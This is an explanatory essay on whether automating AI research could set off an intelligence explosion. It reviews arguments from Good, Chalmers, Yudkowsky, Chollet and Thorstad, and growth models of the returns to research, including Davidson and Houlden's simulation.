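# Intelligence explosion through automated AI research: what could happen once AI matches human researchers at designing and training deep-learning systems

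## What the scenario claims and how AI systems are built

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI that improves AI compresses years of progress into months or less. In the scenario, an AI company's systems become as good as its own researchers at designing and training deep-learning systems, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude. The company uses them to develop the next model, which turns out to be a better AI researcher than the last, so the following round goes faster. The mathematician I. J. Good described such a loop in 1965. Researchers now usually call it recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems design and train their own successors.

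In an example with invented numbers, a company with 2,000 researchers and engineers releases one new model a year. In January, its latest model can do every part of their work as well as they can. The company runs 200,000 copies day and night, and they finish the next model in four months. That model picks better experiments, so its successor takes six weeks. If later rounds took no longer than that, the company would end the year with six new generations instead of one. The main dispute is whether the rounds would really get shorter.

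The idea of an intelligence explosion stayed abstract for decades. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that it became plausible once leading AI systems could program, do mathematics and research, use tools and work coherently for long periods. In June 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published *When AI builds itself*. It describes a company handing over more and more of its development work to AI, but adds that "we are not there yet". Chan, Winter and 20 colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think preliminary evidence supports the possibility of such an explosion. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and senior people from OpenAI and Anthropic.

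Other specialists expect much less. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. Participants with strong views fell into two camps, one expecting fast progress to very advanced systems and the other expecting slower progress that levels off while people are still better at some important things. Participants broadly agreed that an explosion is possible, but agreed very little on how likely it is.

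### How developers build a deep-learning system

A deep-learning system consists of many simple processing units in layers, with connections of different strengths between them. These strengths, called weights, store what the system has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that a training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, until its outputs improve. Developers set up and support this process rather than writing the system's rules by hand.

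Developers choose an architecture, the network's design (usually a transformer), and collect, clean and filter the data. They try out ideas on small models. Next is pre-training, a large run in which the model learns from billions or trillions of examples. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model in post-training, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They evaluate the model throughout and often return to an earlier step because of the results.

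Companies rarely publish the details of how they build their models, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of building a family of models, the larger of which has 32 billion weights. The team made its design decisions using small models to save compute (processing power). Such experiments are often hard to interpret, because small models score no better than chance on some tests and the differences between them are hard to distinguish from random variation. The team therefore had to build a better set of tests before it could trust its experiments.

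The large run then took about 9.5 days on 512 chips and another 35 days on 1,024, and processed 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Two short stages followed, one on data rich in mathematics and code and one on long documents. Post-training took about nine days, during which the team ran each stage several times with different settings. The whole process, from start to final evaluation, took 56 days and cost roughly $2.75 million in chip time.

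That sum pays for carrying out a recipe that the team already had. Commercial companies spend most of the money on finding the recipe, according to Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI. They estimate that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. They put the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released. The estimates are rough, partly because a single MiniMax model accounts for about 40% of that company's training bill and could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. But the final run is the smaller part in all three cases, which suggests that an AI that took over AI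 research would spend most of its compute on finding out what works.

### Labour, compute and data

Building an AI system takes research labour, data and compute. Research labour supplies the ideas, code and judgement, and data is what the model learns from. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes three uses of compute: training compute creates models, experimental compute tests ideas, and inference compute runs finished models. In the scenario, the researchers are themselves finished models, so they need inference compute. A company with a fixed number of chips would have to divide them between running its automated researchers and running their experiments.

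AI can improve when companies buy more chips or through software progress, which means getting better results from the same compute with better algorithms, data and training methods. Software progress matters more for the scenario because it is quick. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can use an improved AI system in its research almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years because it depends on factories and data centres. Most recent work therefore studies a software intelligence explosion, which is driven by software progress alone while the stock of chips stays fixed. An explosion would be more likely if AI also sped up chip production, though that route is slower to start.

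### An ability that produces more of itself

AI research is a self-amplifying capability, meaning that using the ability produces more of it. An AI that designs AI systems can design one that is better at designing them. By contrast, a better weather model gives better forecasts, but those forecasts don't help build the next weather model.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a self-improvement loop that can run through a whole research organisation, including its people, AI agents, automated tests and data centres. It need not be a single program rewriting its own code. A process counts as such a loop only if the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for making further improvements. AI can do a growing share of the work without meeting this condition, and a better component need not make the system a better researcher.

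*From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists two routes to improvement besides better code and designs. AI systems can produce better data for their successors, or they can gain from specialising and dividing the work among themselves.

Weaker loops of this kind already exist. Better computer chips run better chip-design software, but nobody calls this an explosion. According to Chan and colleagues, the difference is that chip-design tools help human engineers, whereas AI could replace people in a growing share of AI research, so each advance would speed up more of the process that produces the next one. Recursive self-improvement does not have to end in an explosion. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies the term even where people still do almost all the work, and where the gains soon fizzle out.

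### Why human-level competence is the threshold

As long as AI can do only part of the work, the part left to people limits how fast the whole can go. If AI did nine tenths of the work on a new model instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would go only ten times as fast. This limit is called Amdahl's law. Anthropic reports that it has already run into it, with AI writing so much code that human review became a new bottleneck. In mid-2026 the company's systems could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but they were still much worse at judging which goals to pursue.

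Full automation of AI research removes that limit. It is reached when AI can do all of this work at least as well as the human staff of a leading company. A company can then enlarge its research workforce by running more copies of the AI.

Chan and colleagues estimate how many automated researchers OpenAI could run. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On one set of AI-research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, so the estimate counts 500,000 tokens as one researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by that figure gives 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. Leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. The calculation assumes that expert-level systems would need about as much compute to run as today's, and it leaves OpenAI no inference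 compute for its customers.

Counting copies also overstates what they can contribute. Tadepalli objects to the standard growth model because it implies that enough first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. A million copies of a mediocre researcher may never have the idea that one excellent researcher has. Tadepalli therefore distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of AI research that a given amount of compute produces. An explosion needs both to rise fast enough. In this model, an explosion can happen even though AI never takes over the last few tasks, if the share left to people shrinks quickly. So full automation may not be strictly necessary, but once it is reached, waiting for people can no longer slow the loop.

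### Cotra's milestones

AI research involves many jobs, from inventing hypotheses to keeping a cluster of chips running. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks it into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it alone). AI can be far ahead of people on some of these tasks and nearly useless on others, so "human-level" does not refer to a single point.

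Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, avoids this by considering output as a whole. She asks how much the leading AI company's progress would slow if it dismissed its entire technical staff. She had earlier defined full automation of AI research as a slowdown of less than 25%, a threshold she admits is arbitrary.

In every major industry so far, removing all the people would stop production entirely. Tractors and harvesters multiply what farmers produce, but they would stand still if nobody could farm. Cotra defines adequacy as the first point at which the machines would make some progress without people, however slow and clumsy. Parity comes when removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people. People may still be better at many important tasks at that point, and losing them would still reduce output significantly. Supremacy comes when removing the people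 would actually raise output, as in chess, where a human partner now only makes the computer play worse.

Her 25% test is somewhat beyond parity. Full automation in the strict sense is further along still, when AI is at least as good as the staff at everything and dismissing them would cause no loss.

Cotra applies the three milestones to both AI research and AI production, which covers the chips, factories, power plants and everything else that AI runs on. In April 2026 she thought that AI had probably not reached adequacy in research, and that the work would stall within weeks without people. But she would not have been "totally shocked" to learn that AI had already reached adequacy. Outsiders might not notice, because no company would hand its research to systems that could only just manage it. She expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years after that,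 and supremacy in research within one more year.

Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* (2026) describes another scale, proposed by researchers in China. It has five levels, and people still lead development at the lower ones. Forecasts depend a good deal on where the forecaster draws the line. Cotra notes that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can double or triple the predicted wait.

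### Five premises

The scenario needs five things to be true.

1. AI reaches the threshold. Chan and colleagues think AI research may fall to automation before most other work, because it is mostly digital, often has clear measures of success, and is the work that AI companies know best. The doubt concerns tasks that nobody can specify or grade cleanly. One possibility in Toner and colleagues is that people keep discovering new kinds of contribution that AI cannot yet make, however much it takes over.

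2. More AI labour yields more progress. It is easy to believe this in reverse, since AI would surely advance more slowly with a tenth of today's researchers. Adding researchers is less straightforward. They duplicate one another's work, and some problems have to wait for the answers to others.

3. The returns outrun diminishing returns. Ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Developers can remove duplicated text from their training data only once, to take an example from Tadepalli. For progress to speed up with a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of research effort has to bring more than one doubling of software efficiency. If it brings less, AI may do all the research and progress will still slow down.

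4. Compute and training time do not stop the loop. Larger models may need larger experiments, and a big training run can take three months or more, however clever the researchers are. Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time, and shows that the most extreme kind of growth, a curve that turns vertical, is impossible unless this time shrinks towards zero. Growth short of that could still be very fast. Companies can also shorten the wait by improving an existing model through post-training instead of starting again.

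5. Other abilities rise too. A machine that is superb at AI research and ordinary at everything else would matter much less to the rest of the world. Anthropic expects the skills to carry over to the rest of science. Some participants at the 2025 workshop found that self-evident, while others thought each new field would demand its own costly data and its own slow trial and error. If they are right, there would be a delay between the automation of AI companies and large effects outside them, and Toner and colleagues note that governments could use that time to respond.

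## The argument from first principles

The argument for an intelligence explosion is older than deep learning. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and dates Good's first sketch of a mechanism to 1959. The version people still quote is the four-step argument in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*.

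1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth does not follow from the third. As Ord points out, Good assumes that the process repeats, with the first machine designing a second, the second a third, and so on. But each machine starts with the easy improvements already made. Good also assumes, without saying so, that the difficulty of the next improvement never grows faster than the designer's ability.

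Suppose a machine needs a year to design a successor that works twice as fast. If each further doubling in speed takes one and a half times as much work as the last, the successor finishes the next one in nine months, and the machine after that needs less than seven. If each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, the successor needs 18 months and the next machine needs 27. The machines keep getting faster in both cases, but the time between improvements shrinks only in the first.

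A blog post from CITP, Princeton University's centre for technology policy, gives a mathematical counterexample. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, after time T it reaches roughly T log T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. According to the post, machine design very plausibly has diminishing returns of this kind, as chess does. If so, machines could keep improving themselves forever without an explosion.

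### The proportionality thesis

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) made the missing step explicit. His version has three premises: AI will reach human level; soon afterwards it will surpass the most intelligent human; and soon after that it will become superintelligent, as far beyond the best human mind as that mind is beyond a mouse's. "Soon" is deliberately loose and means within decades. Each premise applies only "absent defeaters", such as wars, shortages, lack of interest and deliberate prevention.

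The last premise rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The total improvement depends heavily on whether the gains stay proportionate. If every generation is 10% better than the one before, the 49th is more than 100 times as good as the starting point. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%.

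Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only one type of system that people can build, and only over the required number of generations. As evidence he offers Turing, whose design ability was only somewhat greater than an average person's, but who designed a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important.

Thorstad (2024) raises two objections to this example in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. First, it comes from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries remained to be made, so it cannot show that high returns last. Second, it conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still could not have designed a computer, and Turing's machines could not design anything. These objections seem right, and they leave the thesis with little direct support. Chalmers himself calls diminishing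 returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle.

Chalmers answers another common objection, that there is no single thing called intelligence, by restating his argument in terms of any self-amplifying capability, such as programming, and some other ability that rises with it. Whether abilities are linked in this way is a separate factual question. Chalmers thinks that if no explosion happens, the most likely reason is that people, or the machines themselves, chose not to build the next generation.

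### Returns on reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) frames the thesis in terms of investment. An AI can use its cognitive work to get more computing power or better algorithms, which then produce more cognitive work, and he asks how large the return is.

He illustrates the question with the first artificial nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to is called k. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. The growth was this slow because a small share of the neutrons came late, from decaying fission products, and without them k would have been below 1. If the neutrons released immediately by fission had been enough to give a k of 1.0006 on their own, the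 level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

So the same return can produce growth more than a thousand times as fast if the delay is shorter. Yudkowsky calls an AI "prompt" if it can reinvest its gains without waiting for new chip factories, as in a software intelligence explosion. He stresses that he is not arguing by analogy, since an AI, unlike uranium, might look for ways around an obstacle.

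He then describes three possible worlds. With a return well below 1, progress fizzles because each further gain takes exponentially more computing power, and millions of artificial geniuses achieve only a little more than a single genius would. A return slightly above 1 gives what he calls combustion. AI gradually takes over more of the world's mental work, and growth speeds up as it has in the past, perhaps until the economy doubles in somewhere between a month and a year. A return far above 1 gives an explosion.

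Yudkowsky bases his case for an explosion on human evolution. *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Australopithecus*, so he argues that better brains did not become drastically harder to produce. He adds that people have never been able to use their inventions to give themselves larger or faster brains, whereas an AI could do something like that. He admits that this summary is "incredibly oversimplified". Evolution is also very different from engineering, so the time it took to produce better brains is weak evidence of how many experiments a better model would require. Yudkowsky leaves open how much harder each improvement in intelligence is than the last, and raising that question is the paper's more lasting contribution.

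### When the designer trains neural networks

Older accounts, such as Yudkowsky's, often describe an AI that could start an intelligence explosion by rewriting its own source code. Good had guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which is closer to what companies now build.

Most of a deep-learning model's knowledge is in its weights, so it cannot improve itself by tidying up its code. To build a better model, an AI has to run experiments and then train a new one, as human developers do. A more intelligent AI may waste fewer experiments, but it still has to run some.

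How long a round of improvement takes depends on what the AI is improving. In Ord's examples, an AI can redesign its scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) in seconds, a better pre-training method takes months, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. The quickest improvements affect only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, so a model that kept redesigning its scaffold while its weights stayed the same would probably make some gains and then stall.

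The system that does the research can train a different model to take over the work, without changing itself. Successive models improve, as do the tools, data and experimental results that each one passes on.

Deep learning seems to make one step in Chalmers's argument easier, the step from human-level AI to something better. He asks whether the method that first produces human-level AI will be "extendible", meaning easy to improve so that it produces better AI. Copying a human brain in software might not be extendible, because a more exact copy is no cleverer than the original. Machine learning probably is, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. The repeated steps after that first one have to wait for training runs.

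### Does intelligence depend on its surroundings?

In 2017 François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, published an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he worked.)

Chollet argues that intelligence is always adapted to particular problems, a particular body and a particular culture. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human company don't develop human intelligence. People with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. It took a whole civilisation to develop AI, so Chollet sees no reason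 to expect one AI to develop a better one by itself.

The theorem matters little because it averages over every possible world, including worlds with no patterns. Yudkowsky's counterexample is a rule for predicting a coin of unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the chance of heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so 150 heads and 75 tails give about two thirds. It works for a coin with any bias and loses very little accuracy if the coin is fair. In a world with patterns, then, some methods are more general than others. Chollet also relied on the AI of 2017, when a system could play Go or classify images but not both. That example is now well out of date. Conitzer describes today's systems as able to program, do mathematics and use tools.

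The argument from culture is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky's best reply is AlphaGo Zero, a program that became far better at Go than any person within three days of playing against itself, without human games or the centuries of knowledge behind them. But Go has exact rules, and a computer can play out a game with very little computation. No simulator can predict how a large training run will turn out. Chollet's point about surroundings therefore still holds in a narrower form, because an AI researcher would need to run experiments. That is much less of an obstacle than needing a childhood or a body, since an AI company already has the data centres.

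Yudkowsky himself allows for bottlenecks. He suggests that if AI researchers' brains ran 1,000 times as fast, with access to computers but no new experiments in physics or biology, progress might speed up only 50-fold. Giving today's researchers processors 1,000 times as fast might speed it up fivefold at most. These figures are guesses, but they show that someone can accept a severe bottleneck and still expect an enormous acceleration.

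### Harder discoveries

Chollet's other main argument is that science advances linearly even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially. He had made this argument earlier, with a simulation, in the blog post *The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet, 2012). The simulation gives a new field 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one after another, and each picks the most valuable set of discoveries they can make with a fixed amount of effort. On average, the first researcher scores 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246.

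He then imagines an AI that uses each discovery to speed up its search for the next. Because each discovery is worth less than the last by a constant factor, the AI's total knowledge approaches a ceiling, and so does its speed. Progress then falls towards zero, because the discoveries keep shrinking while the AI's speed levels off.

The model is coherent, but its conclusion depends on assuming that there is a limited amount to discover about intelligence and that the value of discoveries falls exponentially. Chollet's own simulation fits the second assumption poorly. The score drops by 61% from the first researcher to the second but by only 21% from the second to the third, whereas in an exponential decline it would drop by the same percentage each time. He also concedes that progress could be exponential at first if enough big discoveries remain. That early period might be enough for an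 intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear, but he blames human bureaucracy, which he would not expect to hamper a single unified AI. He gives little evidence for this, and Thorstad counters it well by arguing that discoveries get harder because the easier problems have already been solved, which would be as true for AI researchers as for human ones. Adjusted for inflation, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s.

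The best reply is that even if all of this is true, research effort can grow too. Chip research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, by figures that Thorstad himself cites, but chips kept improving exponentially because companies put in far more money and people. With automated AI research, the extra effort would come from the feedback loop itself, since better software lets the same chips do more research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues on this basis that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. The outcome therefore depends on whether research effort grows faster than ideas get harder to find, a comparison that growth models express as the returns to research.

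Bottlenecks may also limit how much AI research speeds up. In a later interview on the AI Podcast, François Chollet calls recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing", but says that speeding up one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. Thorstad agrees that an algorithm, like a project under Amdahl's law, is held back by whichever part cannot go faster. But the limit may be high. Even if bottlenecks held AI research to ten times its present speed, it would make a decade's progress in a year.

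### How much growth the scenario needs

Thorstad takes the singularity hypothesis to mean that AI's general intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond the human level. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad's broadest objection is that claims like this need extraordinary evidence, because fast growth so often levels off. The world's population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from 1960 predicted that it would become infinite in 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

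This is a strong argument against trusting a curve just because it has fitted so far, but a much weaker one against the more modest claim that AI could compress years of progress into months. Ord notes that a tenfold speed-up could make research dangerously fast even if the curve kept its shape and never approached infinity. Thorstad says in a footnote that weaker economic claims, though highly contentious, "merit serious consideration". The claim of a tenfold speed-up still needs evidence, but it doesn't require growth to accelerate through many orders of magnitude.

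He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance.

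Ord answers that whether progress is linear often depends on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Chalmers had already noted in 2010 that his argument would fail on a suitably rescaled measure of intelligence. The choice of scale therefore can't settle the dispute. A speed-up factor avoids this problem because it compares how long two research efforts take to reach the same point, and that comparison is the same on any scale.

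### The "self" in self-improvement

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that recent progress in coding and mathematics doesn't show that models are getting better at the parts of research that no program can check. Much of that progress comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the model's answer is right, a method well suited to code. Replacing human judgement requires another source of training signal, and Salvaggio thinks models cannot yet generate equally good signals for every part of their own development.

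Salvaggio also doubts that many copies of one model can supply the necessary variety, since their shared training may lead them to the same tasks and ideas. He compares this closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until there is only noise. He cites an experiment in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers and persisted with approaches that had clearly failed.

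The successor-model picture answers part of this. The "self" is a line of models inside a research organisation, and the loop is open to the world because its experiments bring in new information. If a million copies share a mistaken idea about training, a training run can still show that it is wrong. But this helps only if the AI chooses an informative experiment and revises its view after seeing the result, and those are the skills Salvaggio finds missing. Ord partly shares this worry, suggesting that even unlimited computing power might not make AI good at work whose quality no algorithm can rate.

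Salvaggio describes the need for variety as difficult, not impossible, to meet, so his objection is mainly about whether AI will reach human level at research. An AI that cannot abandon a failed approach is not yet a human-level researcher, and its shortcomings are weak evidence of what would happen once an AI could.

### What is left to measure

Argument alone can establish that the loop is coherent. Chollet accepts that self-improving systems exist, and Thorstad does not claim that an explosion is physically impossible. Argument can also show that the outcome depends on how quickly improvements get harder compared with the growth in research effort, and on how long each round takes. But both values depend on facts about deep learning that no definition of intelligence can supply, such as how much progress extra researchers bring when compute is scarce and whether AI can learn to judge which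 experiments are worth running.

Ord shows that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the growth curve, even good measurements of returns over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out growth towards a vertical asymptote, because later returns may rise or fall. A small error in the measured return can also reverse the forecast if the return is close to the threshold between growth that speeds up and growth that fades.

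## Growth models of the feedback loop

Most recent models of an intelligence explosion start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. It sets research effort against the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. For AI software, it reads:

growth rate of S = k · L^λ · S^(−β)

S is software efficiency, or how much useful AI work a company gets from a given amount of compute. L is research labour, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) captures crowding. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but makes it only about 1.5 times as fast if λ is 0.6, because teams duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) captures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a β of 0.5, the same staff improve software about 30% more slowly after each doubling of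 S.

With a fixed staff, progress would keep slowing. To hold the growth rate of software efficiency (S) steady, a company has to increase its research labour (L) fast enough that L^λ grows as fast as S^β. Each doubling of research labour then yields λ/β doublings of software efficiency, a ratio called the returns to research, or r.

Full automation changes where the labour comes from. The researchers are now copies of an AI system running on a fixed stock of chips, so when the software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many of them. L is therefore proportional to S, and the equation becomes (with a new constant, k′):

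growth rate of S = k′ · S^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and progress speeds up as software improves. If they are equal, r is 1 and software keeps improving at the same exponential rate. If λ is smaller, r is below 1 and progress slows, because each improvement adds too few researchers to make up for the harder problems.

The weakest step is the claim that labour rises in proportion to S. This is reasonable if S measures how efficiently a finished model runs. But many software improvements make models more capable instead of more efficient to run, so Chan and colleagues have to assume that a gain in ability is worth a proportional number of extra researchers, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". Ord describes the usual result as a "labour explosion", since the model covers the number of AI workers but not their intelligence. He regards it as a lower bound, because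 the AI could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that brought more progress.

### A worked example

Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation takes three months. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next one takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. If r is 2, β is 0.3 and this factor is about 0.812. The doublings take 3 months, 2.4 months, 2.0 months, 1.6 months and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take a total of 3/(1 − 0.812), or about 16 months.

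| r | β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 19% shorter | 14 months | just under 16 months | 16 months |
| 1.2 | 0.50 | 7% shorter | 22 months | 34 months | 45 months |
| 1 | 0.60 | the same | 30 months | 60 months | no limit |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 11% longer | 50 months | 192 months | no limit |

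Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient, and twenty about a million times. The million-fold gain takes 16 years with an r of 0.8 and less than three with an r of 1.2. Yet the two cases look much alike in the first year, with three complete doublings for 0.8 and four for 1.2. An outside observer might need well over a year to tell which was happening.

The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, but how quickly it does so also depends on λ. Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, averages of estimates from three areas of AI research, which give an r of about 1.4. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, and each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last. Progress becomes ten times as fast as at the start after about 17 months. With the same r but a λ of 0.6, this takes about 37 months. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers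 more than doubles the pace, which is the opposite of crowding, and both Ord and Tadepalli restrict λ to 1 or less. The figure of 17 months is therefore probably too short, even if the estimate of r is right.

### Why a real process stops short of infinity

If r stayed at 2, the equation would give infinitely many doublings of software efficiency within 16 months. After the fortieth, software would be a trillion times as efficient as at the start, and the next doubling would take less than 40 minutes. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. A model can still be useful if it is accurate for only part of the growth.

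Software can only improve so far. No algorithm will make a pocket calculator perform like a top scientist, so r has to fall below 1 eventually. Software may stop improving well before it reaches the physical limits, because neural networks may be a worse design than some alternative, or because the training data lack information on many subjects. Chan and colleagues also point out that economists have tested these equations on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in an explosion.

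The other limit is on speed, because a feedback loop moves in steps that each take time, whereas the equation treats improvement as continuous. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who took two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster machines, they would need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three, and the computers would reach infinite speed after four years. This happens only because the time per step shrinks towards zero, which is Ord's condition for vertical growth. If every step took the same time, even squaring the system's ability at each one would not produce vertical growth.

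Ord thinks an explosion might go through several phases. Progress would first continue at the pace human researchers set, then speed up as AI shortens the time each step takes. Once the steps can't get any shorter, growth would settle into a much faster but steady exponential, and finally level off near some ceiling. The acceleration would be temporary, but it could still make AI far more capable.

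### Training time

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied the equation to AI research in March 2025 for Forethought, a research organisation. They argue that the sudden abundance of automated researchers would first make progress jump to a higher speed, and that r would determine whether it then kept accelerating. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which puts r above 1.

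Eth and Davidson's equation leaves out two obstacles: compute for experiments is scarce, and a training run can take months. They answer that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient, so a company could keep shortening them.

However, shorter training runs leave less compute for each model. If a run takes three months and progress becomes ten times as fast, the company has to cut the run to about nine days to keep the same gain per generation. On the same chips, a run that short can use only a tenth of the compute. The company therefore has to use a tenfold improvement in efficiency to shorten training rather than to train a more capable model.

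In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden turn this trade-off into a rule that the company must use one doubling of software efficiency to speed up training each time the pace of progress doubles. In their worked example with an r of 2, the pace doubles after every 3.3 software doublings. The rule raises that to 4.3, which increases the time for all doublings from 16 months to about 20.

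So training time hardly matters as long as companies can keep cutting it. The rule sets no minimum training time, but Ord expects there to be one. If no useful training run could take less than two weeks, say, the company would eventually be unable to use efficiency gains to shorten its runs. Further acceleration would then have to come from larger gains per run or from improving existing models through post-training. Chan and colleagues say that nobody has direct evidence of how far such workarounds can go.

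### Simulating the size of an explosion

Davidson and Houlden build on Eth and Davidson's question of whether progress would accelerate by asking how much it would accelerate and for how long. Their simulation starts when AI first automates all AI research and keeps compute fixed from then on. Research output depends on labour and compute for experiments, with equal weights, which halves the exponent on labour from 0.6 to 0.3. They define r using this lower exponent, so r already allows for some dependence on compute.

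The model needs four inputs, and the authors give each one a range.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Exponent on labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Each run of the simulation draws a random value from each range, then advances one doubling of software at a time. At each step, it adds the time the doubling took to the total, lowers r by a fixed amount and calculates how long the next doubling will take. The amount is set so that r reaches zero, and progress stops, when software reaches its limit. The results of many runs show how often a given amount of progress fits into a given time.

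More than three years of AI progress fit into one year or less in 57% of runs, and more than ten years in 18%. Davidson and Houlden round these figures to 60% and 20%. The same amounts of progress fit into four months or less in 41% and 12% of runs. For comparison, OpenAI took three years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT and three more to get to o3, an early reasoning model. Davidson and Houlden think 30 years of progress in one year is out of reach without a fundamentally new approach to AI, because their upper estimate of the remaining progress is 16 years' worth.

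### Which assumptions drive the result

The immediate speed-up affects the results most. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently supplied half of all AI progress and compute the other half. With compute fixed, three years of overall progress in one year therefore requires software to improve six times as fast as it has recently. The immediate speed-up ranges from 2 to 32, with equal weight on every doubling, so about 60% of the probability lies above 6. Ten years of progress in one year requires a factor of 20, and about 17% of the probability lies above that. The full simulation gives almost the same results, so the headline figures would be about the same if progress jumped once and then stayed at its new speed.

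With the feedback loop, progress speeds up after the jump in some runs and slows down in others, and over a year the two effects roughly cancel out. The loop matters much more over shorter periods. Fitting three years of progress into four months takes an 18-fold speed-up. Only 21% of the range exceeds that, but 41% of the runs achieve it. The evidence for the jump therefore supports the moderate claim about one year, while the more extreme scenarios depend on r.

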